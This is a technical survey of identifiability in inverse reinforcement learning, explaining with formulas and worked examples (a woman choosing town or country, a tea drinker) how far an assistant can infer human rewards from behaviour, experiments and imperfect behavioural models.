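A perfectly rational person would reveal less about her preferences than a noisily rational one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the zero reward and $R_\pi$, the reward for doing whatever she does. One of their methods picks the reward that makes her actions better than the next-best ones by the largest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a tie-breaking rule that nothing in her behaviour supports.

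A noisily rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so how often she errs is evidence of how much she cares. This inference works only if the noise depends on the stakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares kinds of data by the ambiguity about a person's preferences that remains when the data are unlimited. By this measure, someone who acts at random one time in ten, whatever the stakes, reveals exactly as much as someone who never errs.

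### The reward formula

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what noisy behaviour leaves open. Their human maximises her discounted reward plus λ times the *entropy* of her choices, which measures how evenly she spreads them over the available actions. Here λ is the *temperature*, equal to 1/β. Let $V(s)$ be the most she can expect from situation $s$ by this standard, and let $s'$ be the situation that comes next. Then

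$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

and her best policy is the Boltzmann rule. Since $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$ is the denominator of that rule, we can write it as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

Taking logarithms, substituting for $Q$ and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

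An assistant that watches the human for long enough can learn π by counting how often she takes each action in each situation, and it can learn where her actions lead in the same way. It knows λ and γ by assumption, so the only unknown on the right-hand side is $V$.

Her behaviour contains no information about $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $V$ at all, the reward given by the formula makes π her best policy and $V$ her true value function. To see why, put that reward back into the equation for her value, and let $g(s)$ be the difference between the value that results and the $V$ we chose, divided by λ. The equation reduces to

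$$\exp(g(s))=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\exp\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]\big)$$

The right side is an average of terms that are all at least $\exp(\gamma\min g)$. In the situation where $g$ is lowest, this means $\min g\ge\gamma\min g$, and because γ is below 1, $\min g$ can't be negative. The same argument in the situation where $g$ is highest shows that $\max g$ can't be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere, and the resulting value is the one we chose.

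Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 situations and 4 actions in each, a reward function has 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so a policy has only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of $V$, one for each situation.

This human differs slightly from the one in the cup example, whose values did not include entropy. Skalse and colleagues show that the two versions of noisy rationality leave the same ambiguity.

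### Town or country

Suppose a woman lives either in town or in the country. Each year, wherever she is, she stays with probability 0.8 and moves to the other place with probability 0.2. Call the town situation 1 and the country situation 2. When she is in town, the formula gives

$$R(\text{stay})=\lambda\ln 0.8+V(1)-\gamma V(1),\qquad R(\text{go})=\lambda\ln 0.2+V(1)-\gamma V(2)$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

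$$R(\text{stay})-R(\text{go})=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(\text{stay})}{\pi(\text{go})}+\gamma\big(V(2)-V(1)\big)$$

$V(2)-V(1)$ can be any number, so the difference in reward can be too. If β is 1.39, as for the tea drinker, then λ is 0.72 and the logarithmic term is 1. If γ is 0.9, the following three reward functions all produce exactly her behaviour. They leave out a constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change her choices.

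| Reward function | A year in town | Leaving town | A year in the country | Leaving the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Town lover | 1 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Country lover | 0 | −10 | 1 | 9 |

The indifferent woman doesn't care where she lives and finds moving a nuisance. The town lover enjoys every year in town, but she makes a large gain when she leaves and loses the same amount when she returns, as she might if town houses cost more. The gain and loss exactly offset her love of the town, so she moves as often as the indifferent woman does. The same is true of the country lover, with town and country swapped.

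This problem doesn't arise with the cups, because the woman faces the same choice the next morning whichever cup she takes, so the $V(s')$ terms are equal and cancel. If she takes the left cup with probability 0.8, its reward is higher than the other cup's by λ ln 4, which an observer who knows λ can calculate exactly. With the house, her choice also determines where she will be next year, so her behaviour reflects a mixture of what she enjoys now and where she wants to be later.

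Some methods assume an answer without evidence. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect treats $V$ as constant. This amounts to assuming that the person considers only her current reward, which would make this woman indifferent.

### Seeing the same person under other conditions

Seeing her act with a different discount factor will help, but more years of the same behaviour won't. At a discount factor of 0.5, the indifferent woman still stays put with probability 0.8. The town lover stays in town with a probability below 0.01, because the immediate gain from leaving outweighs the future years she would lose. The country lover is just as unlikely to stay in the country. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sets of rules about where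 actions lead, determines the reward up to a constant, provided the two cases differ enough.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Suppose we observe two people who share a reward function. The formula has to give the same reward for both of them, for every situation and action:

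$$\lambda\ln\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')]=\lambda\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')]$$

Only $V_1$ and $V_2$ are unknown, so these are linear equations with two unknowns for each situation. Let $|S|$ be the number of situations, $I$ the identity matrix, and $T^i_a$ the matrix of probabilities that action $a$ takes person $i$ from each situation to each other one. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

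$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

The *rank* is the number of independent equations. It can never reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. If the two people differ only in their discount factors, the condition is that their actions lead to sufficiently different places. The house meets this condition because staying and moving never lead to the same place.

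The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 situations and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also recovered a reward on a grid of 100 squares by changing how often moves went astray. But even when a pair meets the condition, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike.

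The main difficulty is finding the data. Comparing two people with different discount factors only works if they want exactly the same things, which is a lot to assume. It is more realistic to watch one person while her surroundings change, as Rolland and colleagues suggest for financial markets. An assistant could also change her surroundings on purpose.

A deadline can also provide the variation. Suppose the woman will emigrate in ten years, after which it won't matter where she lived. In the last year her choice has no effect on the future, so the odds of her staying depend only on $R(\text{stay})-R(\text{go})$, as with the cups. If she loved the town, she would sell up then. Cao and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards that don't change over time, if the person can reach every situation and has sufficiently varied routes. The observer must see many people, or one person many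 times, approach the same deadline.

We could also assume that her reward depends only on her situation and not on what she does there. Observing one person in one environment is then often sufficient, but there may be no reward of this kind that fits. To fit her choices in town, $V(1)$ would have to be higher than $V(2)$ by 1.11, and to fit her choices in the country, the reverse would have to hold. So no such reward can explain her behaviour, and an observer who tries this assumption will learn that moving itself matters to her.

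Some preferences cannot be identified from behaviour, however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment that contains a variable the person cannot affect, such as the weather or the stock market. She may love sunshine, but if she can't bring about more of it, that preference never changes what she does. Not knowing this preference is harmless as long as the assistant can't affect the variable either.

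### Other people as a change of surroundings

When several people act together, each person's behaviour affects where the others' actions lead. An observer can therefore easily put a person in a new environment by changing who she acts with. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses this to study people who also care about one another's rewards. Each person in the model maximises her own reward plus some weight times the average reward of the others. The weight is negative for someone who enjoys other people's losses.

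They prove that if the observer sees each person in two groups, and each pair of groups meets the rank condition, then the observer can recover every weight exactly and every person's own reward up to a constant. Adding one person to the original group allows enough combinations. The proof assumes that people know each other's rewards, give the same weight to everyone, and have settled into policies that are noisy best responses to each other, which is more likely among long-time colleagues than among strangers.

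Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea in a cooking game with three chefs who work in pairs and are mildly hostile to each other. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the chefs' inferred rewards was 0.016 when the observer saw all three pairs and 0.225 when it saw only one, with the same total amount of data. They then used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners for the chefs. With a competing method that used data from only one pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

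### When nobody knows how patient she is

All of this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive care units, which differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. The doctors may share a goal but plan over different periods, and nobody has a record of their discount factors.

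Yao and colleagues show that when the rank condition holds and the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits the behaviour or exactly one does, and that one may be false. The observer is better off when no reward fits, because that reveals the mistake.

In the house example, a reward function can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose we see the town lover at a discount factor of 0.9 and again at 0.5, but believe that the second was 0.95. A single reward function still fits everything she does, but under it a year in the country is worth 7.1 more than a year in town, so we would confidently conclude that she loves the country. Any two different discount factors allow a perfect fit in this example.

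Yao and colleagues found the same thing in a small test problem with two experts. They tried discount factors in steps of 0.01, and every pair had exactly one reward that fitted. About 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With a third expert, only the true discount factors fitted, in this problem and in two others. Each new expert adds an equation for every action in every situation but only one unknown per situation, so wrong discount factors are less likely to fit. However, these problems were small and their policies were known exactly. When the observer has to estimate the policies, it must accept approximate fits, and more wrong discount factors will pass.

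### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An assistant doesn't always need to know the true reward. Skalse and colleagues propose judging ambiguity about the reward by what the assistant will use the reward for. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use.

For a noisily rational person, part of the ambiguity is *potential shaping*. This adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, where Φ can be any function of the situation. Over a whole lifetime, the additions come to

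$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each term cancels part of the next. Only the starting situation is left, and she has no control over that. All her policies gain or lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. The house prices in the example work in this way. A robot that takes over her task in the same surroundings, with the same discount factor, can use any of the compatible rewards and will do as well as if it had the true one. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between whole courses of action, the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots, leave almost the same ambiguity.

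The other part of the ambiguity is what she is rewarded for. If leaving town always takes her to the country, her behaviour can't show whether she values leaving or arriving. Only the average reward for each action affects her choices, so her behaviour is consistent with any rewards for the possible outcomes that give the same average. This matters only when something changes where her actions lead.

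Help usually changes that. Suppose an assistant offers to do all the woman's moving for her, so that she can live wherever she likes. If the gains and losses came from her own act of moving, they disappear, and only the yearly rewards remain. The assistant should then take the town lover to town and the country lover to the country, but it can't tell which of them it is helping. If the gains and losses came from the change of address, whoever arranges it, they still cancel out her love of the town, and the assistant may as well leave her where she is. She behaved the same way in all these cases when she acted alone.

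Economists have the same problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Rolland and colleagues mention a tax on financial trades. Investors' past trades may be enough to predict how they will trade under the present rules, but we need to know their preferences to predict what they would do under the tax.

However, a change of environment does not always cause problems. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed behaviour will work in a new environment if and only if watching the person there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the traveller around. The reward was never identifiable, because the traveller can't affect the wind. But after they observed four experts under different wind conditions, a fifth did not narrow down the reward any further, and a reward learned from the four gave the right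 policy under new winds. An assistant can use this test before it acts if it knows how its help will change the results of the person's actions.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If the test fails and no more data are available, the assistant has to act under one of the compatible rewards or find some compromise between them. Most methods simply pick one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the choice with the smallest loss in the worst case:

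$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of compatible rewards, $x$ is what the assistant does, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from doing it if $r$ is the true reward. The assistant can also use the result to work out how much it could lose, whereas the test that Skalse and colleagues propose only shows whether the ambiguity can do harm.

In the worked example, Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles she passes. The task is to estimate how much more she would value always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The rewards compatible with six pieces of evidence about her preferences give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If we picked a compatible reward arbitrarily, the error could be up to 1.64.

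Halving the worst error is useful, but the range still includes zero, so we don't know which way Alice would rather steer. The guarantee also depends on Lazzati and Metelli's requirement that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, there would be no bound on how much the woman might love the town, or on the loss from taking her to the wrong place. When the task is to choose a reward function, the robust choice may not fit the evidence, because a point in the middle of the compatible rewards need not be compatible itself.

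The other approach is to assume something about what people want. Rolland and colleagues do this with a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Observing the firm in two environments is not enough to identify its reward, because the firm can't control its own productivity. But if the observer knows that the reward is some combination of sales, capital and investment, the same data determine it exactly.

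In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) make weaker assumptions and study a harder case, in which what the human wants changes over time. For example, a traveller on a grid may explore, then get thirsty and look for water, then go home. The reward can differ at every step, so it has a separate free parameter for each situation at each step. One of their methods finds a reward that explains the behaviour and changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the journey, keeping the reward constant for as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

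Another of their methods looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing in advance what the features are. It replaces this search with an easier optimisation problem that usually has a similar answer. When they moved the traveller to grids with barriers or sticky squares, the rewards from this method predicted its behaviour almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than those from two earlier methods.

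Simplicity helps here, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, because the planner is now fixed and can't absorb the complexity of her behaviour. But simplicity is still an assumption about what she wants, and correcting it takes a lot of data. In tests with five real changes of reward, the method that minimises changes found all five from eight million recorded journeys, an average of 3.5 from one million, and 1.1 from 200,000. With too little data, this method tends to make people's wants look steadier than they are.

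## A human who responds to the assistant's chosen policy

Cao and colleagues proved that seeing someone act under two sufficiently different sets of conditions is often enough to identify her reward. A passive observer has to wait for the conditions to change, but an assistant can change them itself, for example by locking a door to see which way she goes instead. Such an *intervention* can settle questions that watching alone never would, but it can also hinder what she is trying to do.

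### What experiments can settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who picks a series of environments and sees how the same agent behaves in each. Their examples are a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze and an engineer who asks a driver to cross different terrains. They assume that the agent is perfectly rational, that its reward depends only on its state, and that the observer sees its whole policy in each environment.

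Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about the reward into two parts. The first, *representational unidentifiability*, remains after every possible experiment. A constant reward fits any behaviour, and a rational agent's choices don't depend on the zero point or scale of its rewards. Amin and Singh prove that any other difference between two rewards affects behaviour in some environment. They therefore ask the observer to find the reward only up to zero point and scale, and only for agents whose reward isn't constant.

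*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity between rewards that fit the behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments. For example, the town lover and the country lover move equally often under one set of conditions but not under others. More experiments can remove this ambiguity, and an observer who can create any environment needs surprisingly few.

The method first looks for the agent's favourite situation. It pairs up the situations and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst situation. In every other situation $s$, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that sends it to the worst situation for good with probability α and to the best one with probability 1 − α. On a scale where the worst situation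 is worth 0 and the best 1, the agent stays if

$$R(s)>1-\alpha$$

and gambles if the inequality goes the other way. The observer starts with α = 0.5 and halves the range of possible rewards with each answer. It does this for all the situations at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of situations and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 situations and an error of 0.01, it takes 10 experiments to find the best situation, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles. The observer doesn't need to know the discount factor, because both options last for ever.

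Each of the 27 experiments involves more than one observation because it reveals a complete policy, and the last seven alone involve nearly 7,000 choices. The method also cannot recover from a wrong choice. If $R(s)$ is 0.7 and the agent wrongly gambles at α = 0.5, the search continues below 0.5 and never reaches 0.7.

### When only some environments are available

Few experimenters can send a mouse from one corner of a maze to the other at will, but they can add walls. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed set of environments. Before each experiment, the observer calculates the share of the remaining rewards that each environment would rule out if the agent gave the least helpful answer, then picks the environment with the largest share.

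Let $V_n$ be the share that the best possible strategy can guarantee to rule out with $n$ experiments. An experiment never rules out more by coming later, since earlier ones may already have excluded the same rewards. It follows that each greedy step closes at least $1/n$ of the gap to $V_n$, and after $B$ steps the gap is at most

$$V_n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{B}\le V_n\,e^{-B/n}$$

If the best strategy could rule out 90% of the rewards with 10 experiments, the greedy rule is guaranteed to rule out at least 89% with 45. This guarantee is relative to the best strategy, so if no available environment separates two rewards, the greedy rule won't separate them either.

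In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, the largest error on any square was above 5, even for the best of the many mazes and settings tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods.

### An assistant that commits first

An assistant can run experiments without building walls, because its own policy is part of the human's surroundings. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, turn this into a model of assistance. At the start of each episode the assistant commits to a policy $\pi_A$ and tells the human what it is. She then chooses her response. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. From her point of view, the assistant's choices are now just facts about where her actions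 lead:

$$P_{\pi_A}(s'\mid s,a^H)=\sum_{a^A}\pi_A(a^A\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^H,a^A)$$

Each time the assistant commits to a new policy, the human faces a new decision problem with the same reward. Because the assistant commits first, the human responds to a fixed policy, which avoids the circularity of each side's best policy depending on the other's.

Suppose a woman takes a break every afternoon in either the garden or the library, and an assistant leaves tea in one of the two. She may be a tea lover, who values tea at 3 and the garden at 1, or a garden lover, who values the garden at 3 and tea at 1.

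| Assistant's policy | Tea lover | Garden lover |
|---|---|---|
| Tea in the garden | Garden 4, library 0: goes to the garden | Garden 4, library 0: goes to the garden |
| Tea in the library | Garden 1, library 3: goes to the library | Garden 3, library 1: goes to the garden |

While the tea is in the garden, the two women behave identically, even if they are noisily rational. When the assistant moves the tea to the library, a rational woman reveals her preference in one afternoon. If she is noisily rational with a β of 1.39, she makes the better choice with probability 16/17, so a few afternoons are enough to identify her preference.

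### How much control the assistant needs

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the assistant's policies can produce arbitrary dynamics, then for every reward there is a single policy that identifies it. The human's best response to that policy fits only the true reward, apart from the representational ambiguity. However, the assistant has to know the reward to construct the policy. It can instead guess a reward, play the policy that would identify it, and find out in one episode whether the guess was right. This test is fragile because, in the proof, the policy makes the human exactly indifferent between two actions in every situation but one, and she has to choose the same action each time.

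Real assistants have much less control. Kleine Büning and colleagues discuss a measure of influence from earlier work, the largest change an agent can make to the probabilities of what happens next by switching actions. An assistant with zero influence can only observe passively, and if the human has zero influence, her actions reveal nothing. They leave open how the speed of learning depends on influence between these extremes. This measure may not suit that purpose because it takes the maximum over all situations, so an assistant with complete control of a single door gets the top score.

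The human's influence matters as much as the assistant's. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the human's actions make no difference in one environment and a slight difference in the other. This satisfies the rank condition, but if the human is only approximately optimal, the learned reward can perform very badly in a new environment.

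### Learning while helping

Kleine Büning and colleagues propose an algorithm for a perfectly rational human. In each episode, the algorithm picks a reward at random from those that fit her responses so far, commits to the policy that would be best if that reward were the true one, and observes her full response. If her response would be suboptimal under that reward, the algorithm rules the reward out. It never chooses a policy only to gain information.

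They prove that the average regret falls to zero, but not how fast. The proof assumes that if a wrong guess leads the assistant to a bad policy, at least one of the human's best responses to that policy is inconsistent with the guess. It also assumes that she breaks ties between best responses at random, so that this response eventually appears.

The tea drinker example shows that an algorithm can keep losing when acting on a wrong guess doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose she will soon start work in an office, where the assistant can either bring tea to her desk or drive her to a park as good as her garden, but not both. While she is at home, the best policy under either guess is to leave the tea in the garden, so the algorithm doesn't learn whether she prefers the tea or the garden. It doesn't learn at the office either, because she has no choices to make there. It keeps guessing, is wrong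 on about half the days, and loses 1 a day on average. Leaving the tea in the library for one afternoon would have lost her 1 and shown which she prefers.

In their simulations, the assistant learned despite this problem. A human moved a cart through a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards, while the assistant, which didn't know where the rewards were, could unlock two doors at a time. After a few episodes, the assistant's regret was well below that of a learner that had seen only the human's response to its first policy.

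### When she responds imperfectly

For a noisily rational human, Kleine Büning and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate the reward and the rationality parameter β together. The human's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of either, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged, but the assistant's best policy is the same in both cases. In the simulations, the assistant learned much more from watching the human respond to a new assistant policy than from watching her again under the old one.

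Her mistakes also make planning harder. Suppose she can go to the kitchen, where dinner is worth 3 to her, or to the pantry, where the assistant can give her a biscuit worth 1 or nothing. With a β of 1.39, if the assistant commits to giving her the biscuit, she goes to the pantry by mistake 5.9% of the time, and her expected reward is 2.88. If it commits to giving her nothing, she goes there only 1.5% of the time, and her expected reward is 2.95. But once she is in the pantry, she is better off with the biscuit. The usual planning methods assume that some policy is best from every situation. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, because of her mistakes, there may be no such policy, and they offer an approximate method that allows for those mistakes. In simulations, it did better than treating her as perfectly rational, especially when β was low.

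### Choosing the next experiment

Later work asks which environment to try next. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment $E$ that solves

$$\max_{E}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{R,E}-V^{\pi}_{R,E}\big]$$

where the average is over the observer's current beliefs about the reward. In this environment, even the best compromise policy loses the most compared with knowing the reward. The rule spends nothing on uncertainty that could never affect a decision. In a maze with three goals, it found all three after three layouts. A fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the human had no reason to walk past it, and random mazes missed some too. The advantage was less consistent on simulated robots. For one of them, random choice did as well, and for another, simply copying the expert did better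 than learning any reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee for noisily rational humans. Their method first tries every available environment in turn, until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice. After that it picks the environment whose demonstrations would say most about the parts of the reward it knows least. After $N$ demonstrations, the loss in an environment is at most of the order of

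$$\frac{c}{N}+g_\perp B^2$$

if we ignore logarithms. Here $c$ depends on how many independent features of the reward the available environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. $B$ limits the size of the reward, and $g_\perp$ measures how much good behaviour in the environment depends on features that none of the available ones reveal. The second term doesn't shrink with more data.

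With 100 mazes to choose from, the method did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. This was without the initial round of trying everything, which the proof requires but slowed learning in practice. When all the environments gave the same information, choosing among them made no difference. The method often picked mazes in which the human couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a noisily rational human wanders evenly, which shows she has no preference among the ordinary squares.

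### If she does not know the policy

All these results depend on the human knowing what her actions will lead to. If the assistant moves the tea to the library without telling her, she will still expect it in the garden and go there, whether she is a tea lover or a garden lover. An assistant that believes she knows about the move will put the odds that she loves the garden at 16 to 1, and repeating the experiment before she notices the change will raise those odds further.

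The assistant can say where the tea is in one sentence, and in a maze it can show the human the map. A policy for a whole household would be far harder to explain, and she would have to work out her best response to it. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case where she sees only the assistant's actions.

She must also respond as the assistant assumes she will. If she doesn't, for example because the assistant has the wrong β, Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal. Habitual mistakes can look like preferences in every environment, although some interventions are designed to expose mistaken perceptions. She could also mislead the assistant deliberately. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows how a follower who knows the leader's rewards can steer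 what the leader learns. A shared reward removes the motive for this and may give her a reason to signal what she wants.

Finally, her preferences must stay the same from one experiment to the next, or at least not change in response to the experiments. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change over time, but only on a schedule fixed before the game begins. They prove that, without this restriction, an assistant faces fundamental limits on what it can learn.

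### A human who is too good at responding

An assistant may learn very little from a human who responds perfectly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call this problem the "curse of expertise" in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, which studies a robot that acts first and then sees both the human's response and a noisy measurement of their shared reward. For example, if a self-driving car changes lanes too aggressively, other drivers brake and nobody gets hurt, so the car sees nearly the same result as after a careful lane change.

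In their worst case, the human can either let the robot's action stand or override it for a safe reward. She overrides unless the action is already close to the right one, so nearly every action earns the same reward. To bring its average regret down to ε, the robot needs at least on the order of

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{(d-2)/2}$$

rounds, where $d$ is the number of unknown quantities in the reward. With 12 unknowns and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100,000 rounds. The robot would learn far faster if she sometimes let its mistakes happen.

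In other tasks, her response reveals almost everything. If a robot drops a load in the wrong place and she carries it the rest of the way, the robot can see where it should have gone. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a case like this, total regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\log^2 T$ if the robot watches her, compared with $\sqrt T$ if it sees only the reward.

### The price of an experiment

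Amin and Singh count the experiments but not the reward the agent loses through them, even though an experiment may leave the agent in its worst situation permanently. An assistant has to include this loss because it shares the human's reward. Moving the tea to the library reduces her reward by 1, and knowing her preference increases it by an average of 1 for each day she works at the office, so the experiment is worthwhile if she will work there for more than a day. If she were going to stay at home, knowing her preference wouldn't help, and the assistant should leave the tea in the garden.

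Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study this trade-off for a leader facing a noisily rational follower. They measure how much the leader would learn from an action by its *Fisher information*, which is high when the follower's response depends strongly on the unknown preference. For a choice between two options, the information about the difference in their values is $\beta^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing one of them. A choice that the follower makes either way half the time is about 25 times as informative as one she makes the same way 99% of the time. She also loses little by choosing wrongly between two nearly equal options. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimate converges on the truth even when the leader weighs learning against its own losses. Their leader and follower have separate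 losses, however, so the leader can ignore what the follower loses from its experiments.

Robots that work alongside people face the same choice. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) warns that a robot that seeks the largest expected change in its beliefs may spend too long on situations that are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that can learn while helping, by doing the jobs that would serve almost any goal. This leaves the person with jobs that serve only a few goals, so her next action is better evidence of what she wants. In Shah's pie example, if Alice were at home, a robot that made the crust would leave her to fetch the filling.

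## A human who differs from the assumed model

An assistant that changes a person's surroundings to see how she responds still needs a behavioural model to interpret her response, and nobody has a fully accurate model of how people act. Whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct preferences depends on which part of the model is wrong and on how much the assistant already knows about the form of her reward function.

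### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an assistant that assumes a planner $f$ when the person's real planner is $g$. If her true reward is $R^*$, then with unlimited data the assistant settles on a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is *robust* to $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ would yield an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under $f$.

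Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, which is enough for an assistant that takes over the person's task. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the assistant has to choose between second-best options.

They prove that $f$ tolerates $g$ exactly when $g=f\circ t$, where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one, so the person must act just as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. This result determines which human behaviours each of the common models tolerates.

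An assistant that models a person as perfectly rational cannot treat any of their choices as a mistake. Rewards with the same best policies produce the same optimal behaviour, so $f\circ t$ equals $f$. If a tea drinker once takes coffee by mistake, the assistant has to conclude that she likes both equally.

The Boltzmann-rational model does better. The rewards that fit a noisily rational person's behaviour already rank all policies in the same order. The only other change that keeps this order is rescaling the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β. So by the stronger standard, this model tolerates a wrong β but no other error. If she reaches for the left cup with probability 0.8, a β of 1.39 implies that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and a β of 2.77 implies 0.5 more, so she prefers tea either way. But the true β must be the same in every situation. If she is careful at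 work and careless at home, the assistant will overestimate how much she cares about work.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. Suppose a woman likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but picks tea 80% of the time, water 15% and coffee 5%. The assistant will correctly bring her tea, but when the tea runs out it will bring her water, even though she prefers coffee.

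The maximum-entropy model describes the person Cao and colleagues studied, who also values spreading her choices evenly. By the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong weight on entropy. It leaves the same ambiguity as the Boltzmann model, but the two are not interchangeable. Suppose one street has a single restaurant worth 1 to her, and another has three worth 0.5 each. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the second street is worth 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.6, so she goes there 65% of the time. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the second street has the better food.

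| Assumed model | Errors that leave her best policies correct | Errors that leave her ranking of policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | Wrong weight on entropy |
| Any of these, with a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead | Not tolerated | Not tolerated |

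### A slightly wrong discount factor

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because designers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. The indifferent woman from the town and country example finds moving a nuisance and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the assistant knows her discount factor, every reward that fits her behaviour leads to good advice in the same surroundings. If it instead believes her discount factor is 0.95, one reward that fits assigns 0.5 to a year in town, 9 to leaving town, 0 to a year in the country and −10.5 to leaving the country. These gains and losses offset each other at 0.95, but at 0.9 staying in town for good is worth 5 and leaving is worth 9. An assistant that learned this reward and then planned with the correct discount factor would move her to the country for no reason.

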